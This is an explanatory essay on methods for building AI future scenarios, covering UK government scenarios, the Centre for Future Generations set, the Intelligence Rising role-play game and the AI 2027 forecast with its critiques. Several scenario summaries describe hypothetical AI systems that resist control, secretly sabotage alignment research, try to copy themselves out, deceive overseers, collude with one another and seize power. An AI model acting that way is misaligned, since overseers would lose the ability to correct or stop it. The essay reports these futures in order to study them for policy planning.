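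## How do futurists build a set of alternative futures?

Tegmark chose his twelve futures himself. Futurists who work for governments and companies usually want a more systematic method, partly to avoid writing down only the futures they already had in mind. They list the factors that could shape the outcome, combine them in different ways and turn a few of the combinations into stories. Some also ask people to play the leaders of countries and companies, and record what the players do.

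### Two uncertainties, four futures

The simplest method is the two-by-two matrix. Planners choose two critical uncertainties, which are unpredictable factors that strongly affect the outcome, and take two extremes of each. Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate this with their simplified version of Shell's 1972 exercise, in which the two factors are whether the oil producers' cartel stays united and whether the Middle East stays at peace.

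| | Peace | War |
|---|---|---|
| United cartel | Present trends continue | An embargo cuts off oil |
| Divided cartel | Oil flows and economies grow | War without a joint embargo |

They develop only the embargo and the continued growth, because they think an analyst would learn less from the other two.

Four futures are easy to remember and discuss, but the matrix covers only two variables. If a planner picks the speed of AI progress and the number of leading companies, whoever writes each story has to decide separately whether the AI systems are misaligned.

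Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies risks from AI, describes a larger grid that combines three assumptions about when AGI arrives (in about five years, in about 20, or "business as usual") with three about how hard it is to make AI safe. Looking at the two factors together can change a planner's judgement. For example, a planner might want AGI to arrive late if safety is hard, but early if safety is easy, because the benefits would come sooner.

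The work grows quickly as planners add factors. When the researchers Hua and Belfield studied how well European competition law would cope with AI, their five factors had 486 possible combinations. They assessed the law against one factor at a time, which made the task manageable but hid any effects of factors acting together.

### Striking out contradictions

General morphological analysis copes with more factors. Planners list the factors, give each a range of values, and strike out values that can't occur together. Suppose a planner considers three factors:

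- who can run the most capable AI: one company, several companies or anyone with a computer;
- how governments control its use: not at all, through national rules, or through a worldwide licence that everyone needs;
- the world economy: growing, flat or shrinking.

These make 27 combinations. Governments could hardly enforce a worldwide licence if anyone with a computer can run the AI, so the planner rules out any combination that includes both. This removes three combinations, one for each state of the economy.

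When there are many factors, checking pairs of values takes far less work than checking every full combination. In a study that Convergence Analysis reviews, Kilian and colleagues used 14 factors with 47 values in all, which makes 15,116,544 combinations but only about 1,000 pairs. Checking pairs can miss some contradictions, because three values can be compatible two at a time but not all together.

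Kilian and colleagues reduced their combinations to four scenarios by asking experts to forecast each factor and then looking for clusters in the answers. The scenarios are therefore only as reliable as those forecasts. The procedure also favours futures that many experts expect, although one reason for writing scenarios is to think about futures that few experts expect.

### From 32 futures to five

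The British government used morphological analysis in 2023 to build scenarios for that November's AI Safety Summit. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes how officials and more than 70 experts began with 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five: AI's capability, who owns it and who can use it, its safety, how widely people use it, and global cooperation.

Five factors with two extremes each gave 32 combinations. Removing those that seemed incoherent or especially implausible left 13, and experts voted to help choose the five most diverse and interesting. The officials accepted that two extremes per factor were "unrealistically binary" and restored the detail when they wrote the stories, so several of the final scenarios have middling scores.

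Eight futures therefore passed the consistency check but were still dropped. The officials also deliberately left out mostly benign futures, because they wanted scenarios that would test policies and most of the experts thought a good outcome would need government action. The five troubling scenarios don't show that most possible futures are troubling.

### The 2026 scenarios

The office replaced this set in June 2026. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) treats job displacement as a sixth uncertainty, separate from adoption, because people can use AI widely without losing their jobs to it. Officials now score each uncertainty from 1 to 5. The ends of each scale are the extremes they consider plausible for 2030, so even a capability score of 1 means AI much better than that of mid-2026. A high score for access means many companies and countries compete at the frontier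 and anyone can use the best systems.

| Future | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These scores are rough. An annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, for example, while the scenario itself gives it a 3.

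The Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios have equally capable AI, and progress slows after 2028 in both. In Slow Burn, public opposition and unreliable systems limit how much AI is allowed to do on its own, and job losses mostly affect junior staff. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download nearly match the best private ones. Small firms benefit, but so do criminals and hostile states, whose AI can run cyberattacks lasting weeks. Even with slower progress, operators occasionally lose control of systems, some of which gather resources and evade shutdown.

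Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also share a level of AI capability. In both, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks. In Augmented Growth, dangerous incidents have pushed allied countries to agree on safety standards. People still review most of AI's work, and many new jobs appear. In Transformation Economy, two American companies hold nearly the whole market and employers replace staff outright. Only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones, and much of the profit leaves Britain. Because the technology is the same in both scenarios, officials can more easily see how much depends on laws, employers and international agreements.

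Take-Off is the only one of the five scenarios in which AI far surpasses people. Automated AI research sets off rapid self-improvement, and from 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The leading American companies have joined in a partnership with their government, and China has nationalised its AI industry. Even a small lead in AI could leave the other side defenceless against cyberattacks, so governments rush to use AI and pay less attention to safety.

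In one scenario, the leading AI system is misaligned. During training it acquired goals that lead it to resist human control, and its operators didn't notice. It now controls critical systems and secretly sabotages work that could limit its autonomy. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but it deceives people well enough that incidents look isolated and fixes appear to work. People still sign off on important decisions, though they almost always approve recommendations that they struggle to understand.

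Many people have good reasons to keep using AI. The systems produce decades' worth of scientific breakthroughs in a few years, and the economy grows as fast as it did in the post-war boom. But unemployment rises above recession levels, and most of the gains go to people who own assets.

The main story stops in 2030, before any catastrophe. In a short outlook to 2040, the officials write that AI systems could disrupt infrastructure or use their scientific abilities to cause harm in order to keep or gain power, and that in the most extreme case this could be an existential threat. Stopping in 2030 gives officials a situation in which they might still act, and the writers don't have to explain how the system would defeat everyone who tried to stop it.

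The office gives no likelihoods for its five futures. It also leaves out any new policy from the British government, so that departments can test their own policies against each future. But the office wrote in the earlier edition that it was implausible for the government to do nothing before 2030, so the scenarios describe what could happen if Britain did not respond. That assumption matters much more for the parts about British jobs and public services than for the race between the United States and China, which Britain could do little to stop.

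### What five futures leave out

Six factors, each rated on a five-point scale, allow 15,625 combinations. Many would be nearly identical, so futurists don't need a scenario for each one, but a set can still miss important combinations. Even if each factor had only two values, it would take at least six scenarios to include every pair of values from different factors at least once.

The office reports no new search through the larger space. Four of the 2026 futures correspond to earlier ones, and Augmented Growth replaced a scenario called "Unpredictable Advanced AI". The officials merged that scenario into Take-Off, together with another called "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge". Both had the highest score for capability, but they differed in almost everything else:

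| Scenario | Access | Safety or security | Use or adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI (2023) | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge (2023) | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Take-Off (2026) | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The 2023 set included very capable AI that was fairly safe, very capable AI that few people used, and very capable AI that anyone could download. The 2026 set has none of these, and its most capable AI is always badly misaligned. This comparison is approximate because the definitions changed somewhat between the two editions.

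This limits what departments can test. Superhuman AI that did what its operators wanted could still lead to a coup or to gradual disempowerment. A department that prepared only for Take-Off would concentrate on misalignment and might overlook both dangers. Very capable AI that spreads slowly is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The officials acknowledge that AI could be highly capable but not widely used, but they generally assume that more people will use better systems.

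The two slow futures may also be too slow. In both, AI in 2030 can complete tasks that take an experienced person days, in fields such as software. By November 2026, five months after publication, the leading model's time horizon had already reached about a work week.

### A second set of five

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, finished another set of five scenarios, *The future of AI*, in April 2025. Each scenario has two endings.

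| Scenario | What happens | One ending | The other ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI hits technical limits | Cheap, useful AI for everyone | Open models fuel a wave of cyberattacks |
| Big AI | A few companies dominate | AI workers drive growth | Governments can't challenge the companies |
| Diplomacy | A serious incident slows development | Controlled progress under licence | Competition starts up again |
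| Arms race | The United States and China compete | Lasting rivalry without war | War after an invasion of Taiwan |
| Take-off | AI automates AI research | Abundance under AI guidance | AI takes control |

Both endings of the Centre's Take-off scenario share the same history up to 2030. By then AI systems run entire organisations, and people approve their recommendations because the AI is nearly always right. In the happier ending, the systems continue to act broadly in humanity's interest, while in the other, most of them were misaligned all along, in different ways.

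In early 2032 small drones kill dozens of political and business leaders within 24 hours, and their replacements all want to build robots much faster. The AI systems have secretly agreed to create a joint successor that will pursue a compromise between their goals, much as the rival systems do in Veld's story. A few of the systems still care about people, so humans keep comfortable zones with a combined area about the size of North America. People may not leave these zones, and by 2196 only 220 million remain. Anyone living in 2030 would see the same evidence in both endings. This makes the scenario a better illustration of how hard it is to detect a patient deceiver than Britain's Take-Off, whose readers know from the start that the system is misaligned.

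The Centre for Future Generations arranges its five scenarios on two axes, fast or gradual progress and centralised or decentralised development, but it built them from nine factors. According to its account of the method, its team listed 25 factors and kept nine that seemed reasonably independent of one another. It defined each as a yes-or-no question. For example, AI research counts as automated if AI agents can make the whole process at least three times as fast, and the American lead over China counts as narrow if it is less than a year. This is more precise than a score from 1 to 5, because two people could later agree on whether the condition held.

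Nine yes-or-no factors give 512 combinations. The Centre publishes four of the rules it used to remove some, and these alone would cut the number to 210. They are less like logical contradictions than one might expect:

- If AI research isn't automated, the Centre removes futures with unsolved alignment, because alignment would matter less.
- It also removes arms races without automated research, because it doubts that governments would compete so hard for less.
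- Unless there is an international agreement, it rules out having both a developer a year ahead of everyone else and a narrow American lead over China.
- It leaves out powerful open models that nobody misuses on a large scale. It considers this future plausible but less useful to policymakers.

The third rule assumes that the leading developer is American. If a Chinese company were a year ahead of everyone, the American lead would be less than a year, and both conditions would hold. The second rule is also doubtful, because governments might race if they expected AI research to become automated, even before anyone had automated it.

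### Who chooses the factors?

The Centre dropped job losses as a separate factor because it thought they would follow largely from how independently AI systems can work. British officials made job displacement a separate factor, and their Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios differ largely because of it. Both choices are reasonable because, as Convergence Analysis notes, the best set of factors depends on the question. A department of employment would learn little from scenarios in which job losses followed from capability, whereas someone studying takeovers might prefer to use the extra factor for alignment.

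The choice of experts also matters. The Centre consulted 20 people and excluded anyone directly affiliated with industry to keep commercial interests out, but this also ruled out people who know what the companies are building. Its advisers included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the writers of AI 2027. The British reviewers in 2026, by contrast, included Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

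Both sets contain a future in which progress slows and one in which AI research speeds itself up. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because at least two experts advised both projects and the Centre read the earlier British scenarios while developing its own. The Centre's team had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, and added the ending without a war after its advisers objected.

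Organisations that reuse a set of scenarios can also change it. When Britain's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios, it assumed advanced AI and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. Those three may suit its long-term plans for hospitals, but it would need the two it dropped, in which AI progresses slowly, to find out which plans depend on AI improving as expected.

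### Acting out the future

A table of factors shows where the world could end up, but it doesn't show how people's decisions would lead there. In role-play, players make decisions, respond to each other and see where they end up. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (2024), by the University of Cambridge researcher Shahar Avin, compares role-play with other ways of exploring the future. Novels and films have to entertain, and they tend to give AI a robot's body. Experts writing alone see only the part of the problem that their own field covers, and surveys collect what people believe without showing why. Role-play brings together people with different kinds of knowledge and makes them respond to each other, though Avin accepts that it depends heavily on the group's expertise and on the facilitator.

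Some evidence suggests that role play can improve predictions. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) cites research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on predicting decisions in conflicts. People predicted these decisions badly when they only imagined themselves as each party, and experts did no better than novices. When people took on the roles and interacted, their group decisions matched the real ones much more closely. But those conflicts had real parties and known outcomes, whereas both the technology and the crisis have to be invented for a game about superintelligence.

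Avin and colleagues ran more than 30 early games, with between three and 70 players. Players could do almost anything, and the organisers encouraged them to take some risks by choosing, about one time in ten, an action they thought the real person in their role had a 10 per cent chance of taking. In one game, players took the roles of the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. It ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 per cent, a universal basic income, an AGI that might not be safe and Chinese plans for a small city on Mars. This freedom produced surprising stories but made the games hard to compare.

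The researchers therefore developed a more structured game called Intelligence Rising. Two teams play states and two play technology companies. On each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions of any kind, such as an alliance or a cyberattack, and divides its research effort between AI projects. Each team decides without knowing the others' choices and can keep its own choices secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, taking into account each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber strength. Research advances through fixed levels up to "radically transformative AI".

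The facilitators reviewed 43 games from September 2020 to July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies usually raced one another. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it in private. Stealing AI models or research secrets was among the most common moves. Companies generally sided with their own country, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Several teams often reached the top level at the same time.

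Good outcomes almost always depended on rivals coordinating. Cooperation usually required a government to step in, for example by nationalising a company or forming a partnership with it, and even then players often deceived one another. The games made the facilitators more worried that a race could start a war, and more willing to accept a Chinese lead if an agreement protected the independence of Western states.

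In RAND's "Day After" exercises, players act as senior officials facing a crisis that has already begun, then return to the present and discuss what the government should do beforehand. RAND used the format in the 1990s for nuclear crises and cyberattacks, and its "Day After AGI" series applies it to advanced AI. Because the organisers write the crisis in advance, the exercises are more useful for exposing gaps in a government's preparations than for discovering how a crisis might arise.

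### Do players behave like real leaders?

Some of the findings from Intelligence Rising follow from its rules. The designers built the game around a race to advanced AI, and successful research always leads to the next level. The races in these games are therefore poor evidence that companies and countries would race in reality. Companies in the game also said one thing to governments about safety and did another. This is more informative because the rules didn't require it, though it could still reflect what players already believed about technology companies.

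Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the people who reported the findings had also designed the game and decided the results of players' actions. Three facilitators supplied all the observations, and they had filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. To reduce their influence on one another, each listed their own conclusions, and then a colleague who had not run any games led a discussion to combine them. But the facilitators had been exchanging lessons for years, so their agreement doesn't count as three independent results.

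Most players already knew a good deal about AI. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and all five conference games took place at events of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about catastrophic AI. Players could make realistic moves in research policy, but their expertise did not necessarily extend to how a president makes decisions. Even American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. China was usually more consistent than the United States in reducing risk, but none of the in-person games took place in China, so this result mainly reflects how people elsewhere imagine its government.

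Real leaders also have months to consult advisers, and they answer to voters, courts or party colleagues. Players make several years of decisions in an afternoon and lose nothing if a war breaks out. That may make them more reckless, or more willing to trust an agreement that a real government would reject. Other facilitators could test which results depend on the game by running it under different rules. For example, they could allow AI progress to stall at any level and see whether the losing side still goes to war.

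## How is one detailed scenario written and checked against events?

The AI Futures Project spent more than a year on AI 2027, a single scenario that forks near the end, whereas the British government and the Centre for Future Generations each published five scenarios. AI 2027 came out on 3 April 2025. It gives dates, revenues and amounts of computing power, so readers can compare it with events as they happen.

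### The story

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) invented a leading American AI company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one. In 2025 its agents are impressive but unreliable. OpenBrain focuses on AI that can help with AI research, and by early 2026 that help makes its software progress 1.5 times as fast as it would be with people alone.

Eli Lifland, one of the writers, summarises the rest in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview. In early 2027 AI has almost automated coding, and China steals OpenBrain's best model. In the intelligence explosion that follows, AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. Along the way the systems develop aims that conflict with their developers' aims. OpenBrain's staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging alignment research, and someone resigns and leaks the evidence to the New York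 Times. A committee of company and government officials then votes on whether to slow down, with China only a few months behind.

In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on. Its AI designs successors that share its aims, and companies and governments hand it more and more of their work. In 2028 robots start building robots in large numbers. The United States and China agree to end their rivalry by building a joint AI to serve them both, but it doesn't serve either country because the systems on both sides are misaligned. By 2030 the AI can survive without people, and it kills nearly all of them with a biological weapon.

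In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain uses its few months' lead to switch to a safer way of building AI. The switch works, though its researchers don't have time to confirm that it has. The two countries again reach a deal, this time between an aligned American AI and a misaligned Chinese one. Humanity survives under the control of a few dozen technology magnates and American officials, an arrangement Alexander calls "technofeudalism" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

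### What happens next?

Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, with some help from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who supplied the overall vision. The team described one period at a time, starting with the world up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped it all and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

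The team says it wasn't aiming for any particular ending. It wrote the race ending first, then a more hopeful branch from roughly the same starting point. For a while the writers looked for a version in which people had much longer than two or three months to solve alignment, but they couldn't make the international politics realistic, which Lifland found instructive. Their failure is some evidence that a long slowdown would be hard to arrange, though it may also reflect the writers' own beliefs about the US and Chinese governments.

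A story that always takes the most likely next step will have too few surprises. Suppose each month there is a 3 per cent chance of some extraordinary event. The best guess for any given month is that nothing extraordinary happens, but the chance of three years without such an event is 0.97³⁶, or about 33 per cent. A writer who followed the best guess every month would leave out something with a two in three chance of happening. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few surprises. But each added surprise would have given critics an easy target, because any particular surprise is unlikely.

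The team also had little idea what the AI's aims would be, so it wrote out several hypotheses and put the one it thought most likely into the story. In that hypothesis, AI comes to value things that help with almost any goal, such as power, for their own sake. Lifland recalls giving this about a 10 or 20 per cent chance.

Research supplements accompany the story, covering computing power, security, the AI's aims, when AI will automate coding, and how fast it will improve after that. The work on computing power and on aims went directly into the plot. The timing forecasts mostly came later, and Lifland told AXRP that they served mainly to explain the team's reasoning, because moving the events by a year would have required extensive rewriting. The story's date came first, from Kokotajlo's judgement and some rough early arguments. Because the timing model was built by people who already had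 that date in mind, it supports the date less strongly than if the model had produced it.

### Between a scenario and a forecast

Kokotajlo and colleagues write that their goal is "predictive accuracy", although a scenario need not be the most likely future. They acknowledge that theirs is one of many possible futures, and compare their task to predicting the course of a third world war. They tried to make the main points, such as the timing, the misalignment and the government's involvement, as likely as they could, then filled in details they knew were individually improbable.

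Even the year in the title is easy to misread. It was the team's *mode*, the single most likely year, and not its *median*, the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. The two differ when a forecast is skewed, as forecasts of AI usually are, because a breakthrough can't come much earlier than now but could come very much later. Here is an invented forecast for the arrival of superhuman AI:

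| Year of arrival | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 22% | 32% |
| 2028 | 17% | 49% |
| 2029 | 12% | 61% |
| 2030 | 9% | 70% |
| 2031–2035 | 15% | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | 100% |

The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, the year the running total passes 50 per cent. This forecaster considers 2027 the most likely single year and still gives a 68 per cent chance that superhuman AI arrives after 2027.

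The team's real forecasts are skewed too. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated when an Automated Coder would arrive, meaning an AI system so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Lifland gave a 10 per cent chance that it would arrive by June 2027, 50 per cent by January 2030 and 90 per cent by October 2070. His estimate therefore takes about two and a half years to rise from 10 to 50 per cent, and about 40 more years to reach 90 per cent.

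Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2027 when the project began but 2028 by publication, and other members of the team expected the explosion later still. Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten suggests reading AI 2027 as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a one in five chance of events moving at least that quickly. According to a comment in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a footnote on the front page described the date as "something like our mode". The title could mislead readers who take the year for a median, and in November 2025 the team added an explanation to the main text to prevent misunderstandings.

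### An earlier attempt

Kokotajlo's earlier predictions gave readers some reason to take his guesses seriously. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published a blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like", which described the next five years of AI year by year. He foresaw models that reason step by step before answering, greater use of computing power on each answer, training runs costing $100 million, and broad American controls on exports of AI chips. In a post announcing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo says he had meant to continue the earlier scenario to AGI and beyond but "chickened out".

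Alexander lists some errors in Kokotajlo's scenario. The export controls came in late 2022, before the mid-2024 date Kokotajlo predicted. AI beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than he expected, and the surge of AI propaganda he described didn't happen.

This is an impressive record for such specific predictions. But people remember the post because it did well, and few revisit 2021 posts that did badly. Alexander was also helping to promote the sequel when he judged it. And by stopping in 2026, Kokotajlo left out the part that would have been hardest to get right.

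### Titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the model behind AI 2027's timing. The model started from METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and extended it until AI could do any coding task as well as the best engineers, but faster and more cheaply. Titotal objected mainly to the shape of the curve. The forecasters gave roughly 40 to 45 per cent weight to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

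If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. The total for an endless series of doublings is

4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The curve reaches an infinite horizon after 45 months, whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. Titotal accepted that such a curve could be a usable approximation over a short period, but found little reason to choose this one. Other curves fitted METR's data about as well. Depending on the curve and the threshold, superhuman coders could arrive within a year, in ten years or never.

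Titotal also ran the model backwards, which implied that AI research in 2025 was about 66 per cent faster than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had estimated that AI had sped up progress in algorithms by only 3 to 30 per cent.

The team conceded several points in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. The backward run had exposed a fault in the code, and fixing it delayed the median by about nine months. That fix, corrections prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the team's own together moved the median for a superhuman coder under Lifland's assumptions from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent. The team paid each critic $500.

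They kept the superexponential curve and now think they should have given it more weight. Their main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. Ordinary exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible with a finite amount of computing power, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. This is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upward eventually, but it doesn't show that the bend has begun or that 10 per cent per doubling is the right amount.

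The two sides also disagreed about whether to publish such a model. Titotal objected to people basing life decisions on a model with so little evidence, and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replied with the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot now and pays off over decades. He argued that a student who refuses to think about when AGI will arrive is in effect assuming it is far away. The team agreed that plans should be robust, but added that a robust plan also has to work if AGI comes soon.

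Lifland is right that nobody can avoid making some assumption, but a model is worth trusting over a considered guess only if it is better than one. This model's forecast moved by 27 months when its builders corrected it. Lifland seems to have expected some such correction. In 2025 his own median was 2030, later than the model's, because he allowed for undiscovered mistakes.

### Marking their own work

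The team first compared the story with events in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), published in February. For each quantity it estimated a pace of progress. If something grew as much in 20 months as it did in 13 months of the story, reality was moving at 13/20, or 65 per cent, of the predicted pace. That was also roughly the overall result. Some of the individual predictions did much better than others:

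| Prediction for 2025 | In AI 2027 | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| SWE-bench Verified score by mid-2025, starting from 72% | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June | October |
| Lead over the next American company | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The SWE-bench score, which measures how well AI repairs real software, rose by less than a fifth of the predicted amount. Most of the descriptive predictions held up, including that agents would work fairly independently on code while assistants for everyday errands would struggle to find users. Some predictions were easy, and the team admits that its account of how companies train a model to follow written rules was already true when it published.

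The overall score depends on how the team averages the predictions. Grouping them by subject gives between 58 and 66 per cent, whereas treating each prediction separately gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. The team reasonably preferred grouping, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result.

The grade also gives a new forecast. In the story, the advance from automated coding to superintelligence takes up 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 per cent of that pace, it would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team thought it would come slightly later, because companies can't keep increasing computing power and staff at recent rates.

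*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the grade in August to between 70 and 90 per cent, and used 75 per cent as its working figure. The rise is hard to interpret because the team had also removed some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmarks, where it had done badly. It counted the chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", as a success. The chapter on the middle of the year, "China Wakes Up", was more of a miss. As far as the team could tell, the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects or prioritised getting more computing power. The largest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI. The team's chosen survey showed no increase, though the team suspected it was the wrong one to use.

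How much AI speeds up AI research is one of the quantities that matters most to the plot, and one of the hardest to grade because nobody can observe it directly. After AI 2027 appeared, METR published a trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools from early 2025. The AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start of the story. This revision made progress since the start look far behind schedule, although the team thought AI's contribution had grown a good deal over that period.

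### The surprise of November 2026

Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR unpublished data on models, computing power and staff, and METR interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

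Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Taking 80 per cent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives the same answer, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of an acceleration that large by November at under 4 per cent. Progress also reached this speed five months earlier than in AI 2027, although a closely related measure had lowered the grade in August.

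Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling is larger than it sounds. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. AI improves through better software and through more computing power. Suppose each had contributed half of the earlier growth. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software progress has to triple for the total to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally,

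speed-up in software progress = √(speed-up in labour)

Tripling software progress then takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty in the first step, Cotra gets a range of four to nine, then settles on about ten because ideas get harder to find over time. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12. The agreement is encouraging but isn't very strong evidence, since people may overestimate how much a tool helps them, as they did in METR's earlier trial.

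Lifland and colleagues brought their forecasts forward sharply. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had thought it as likely as not that AI would be able to replace a company's entire human research staff before 2029. All the forecasters now thought this would probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

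That relies heavily on one investigation, most of which outsiders can't examine. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. A month earlier, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up of its own.

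Even so, the model failed a real test. It had given the result a 4 per cent chance, so the result doesn't rule the model out. But if a rival model had given the same result 40 per cent, the odds favouring the rival over this model should now be ten times what they were before. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion.

The team's expected dates got later during 2025, and then Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought them forward again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was late 2029 in January, mid-2028 in April and November 2027 in August. Forecasters should respond to evidence, but when a median moves by two years in seven months, readers shouldn't attach much importance to the latest estimate.

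### Does a good grade support the ending?

The race and slowdown endings share the same history until the committee votes, so even if every prediction up to that point came true, it would be equal evidence for humanity's survival and its extinction.

The team has so far graded mainly predictions about benchmarks, money, computing power and company behaviour. The catastrophe also requires AI to acquire harmful aims, conceal them well enough, and reach a position from which people can't remove it. Suppose a reader gives a 50 per cent chance to AI research becoming automated by 2028, a 40 per cent chance to seriously misaligned systems if it does, and a 50 per cent chance to nobody stopping those systems if they appear. The chance of catastrophe by this route is then 10 per cent. If the November evidence raises the first estimate to 90 per cent, the chance of catastrophe rises to 18 per cent.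 The reader should be more worried, but the evidence on speed hasn't tested the other two estimates.

Speed has some bearing on them, because a faster intelligence explosion would leave less time to find and correct misalignment. The November estimate is also more relevant than the revenue figures to the dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor, who concede that successful self-improvement would count against their view.

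Other parts of the story could be tested before the end, such as when OpenBrain's staff catch their AI sabotaging alignment research. If AI companies automated most of their research and careful investigators kept finding no such behaviour, the race ending would become less likely, though not impossible, since the AI in the story is good at hiding. That ending would become more likely if sabotage kept happening despite attempts to train it away.

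So far, faster AI research has not come with serious danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models of mid-July was low, though it also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. This fits both endings, in which the AI of 2026 is helpful and the serious trouble starts a year later, but it also fits a future in which that trouble never comes.

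### A recommendation in the form of a story

The team's next big scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), published in July under the full title "AI 2040: Plan A", had a different purpose. The team calls it "a recommendation, *not* a prediction", so it is a normative scenario, though the team considers it plausible enough to aim for. In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention, but the American and Chinese governments act decisively and delay it until 2040.

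The slowdown ending of AI 2027 was also hopeful, but about alignment, which humanity is lucky to find solvable in a few months. Its governments behave roughly as the team expected. AI 2040 tries to be realistic about alignment, but its governments behave as the team hopes they will. The team couldn't find a realistic path to a long slowdown while predicting what governments would do, so they described what governments would have to do to achieve one.

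Critics have to grade such a story differently, by asking whether the plan would work if governments tried it and whether they might try it. If the two governments haven't reached an agreement by the date in the plan, that won't show that the agreement was a bad idea. One reader, commenting on the announcement, doubted that politicians would come to see AI and China as a single problem, and asked why a government that took superintelligence seriously would leave it in the hands of private companies.

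### Scenario scrutiny

The team also used the story to test its own proposals. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends that anyone with a plan for advanced AI do the same by writing a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better and seeing where they get stuck. Scenario scrutiny includes the policy from the start, unlike the British scenarios, which leave out new policy. It tests one plan rather than exploring a range of futures.

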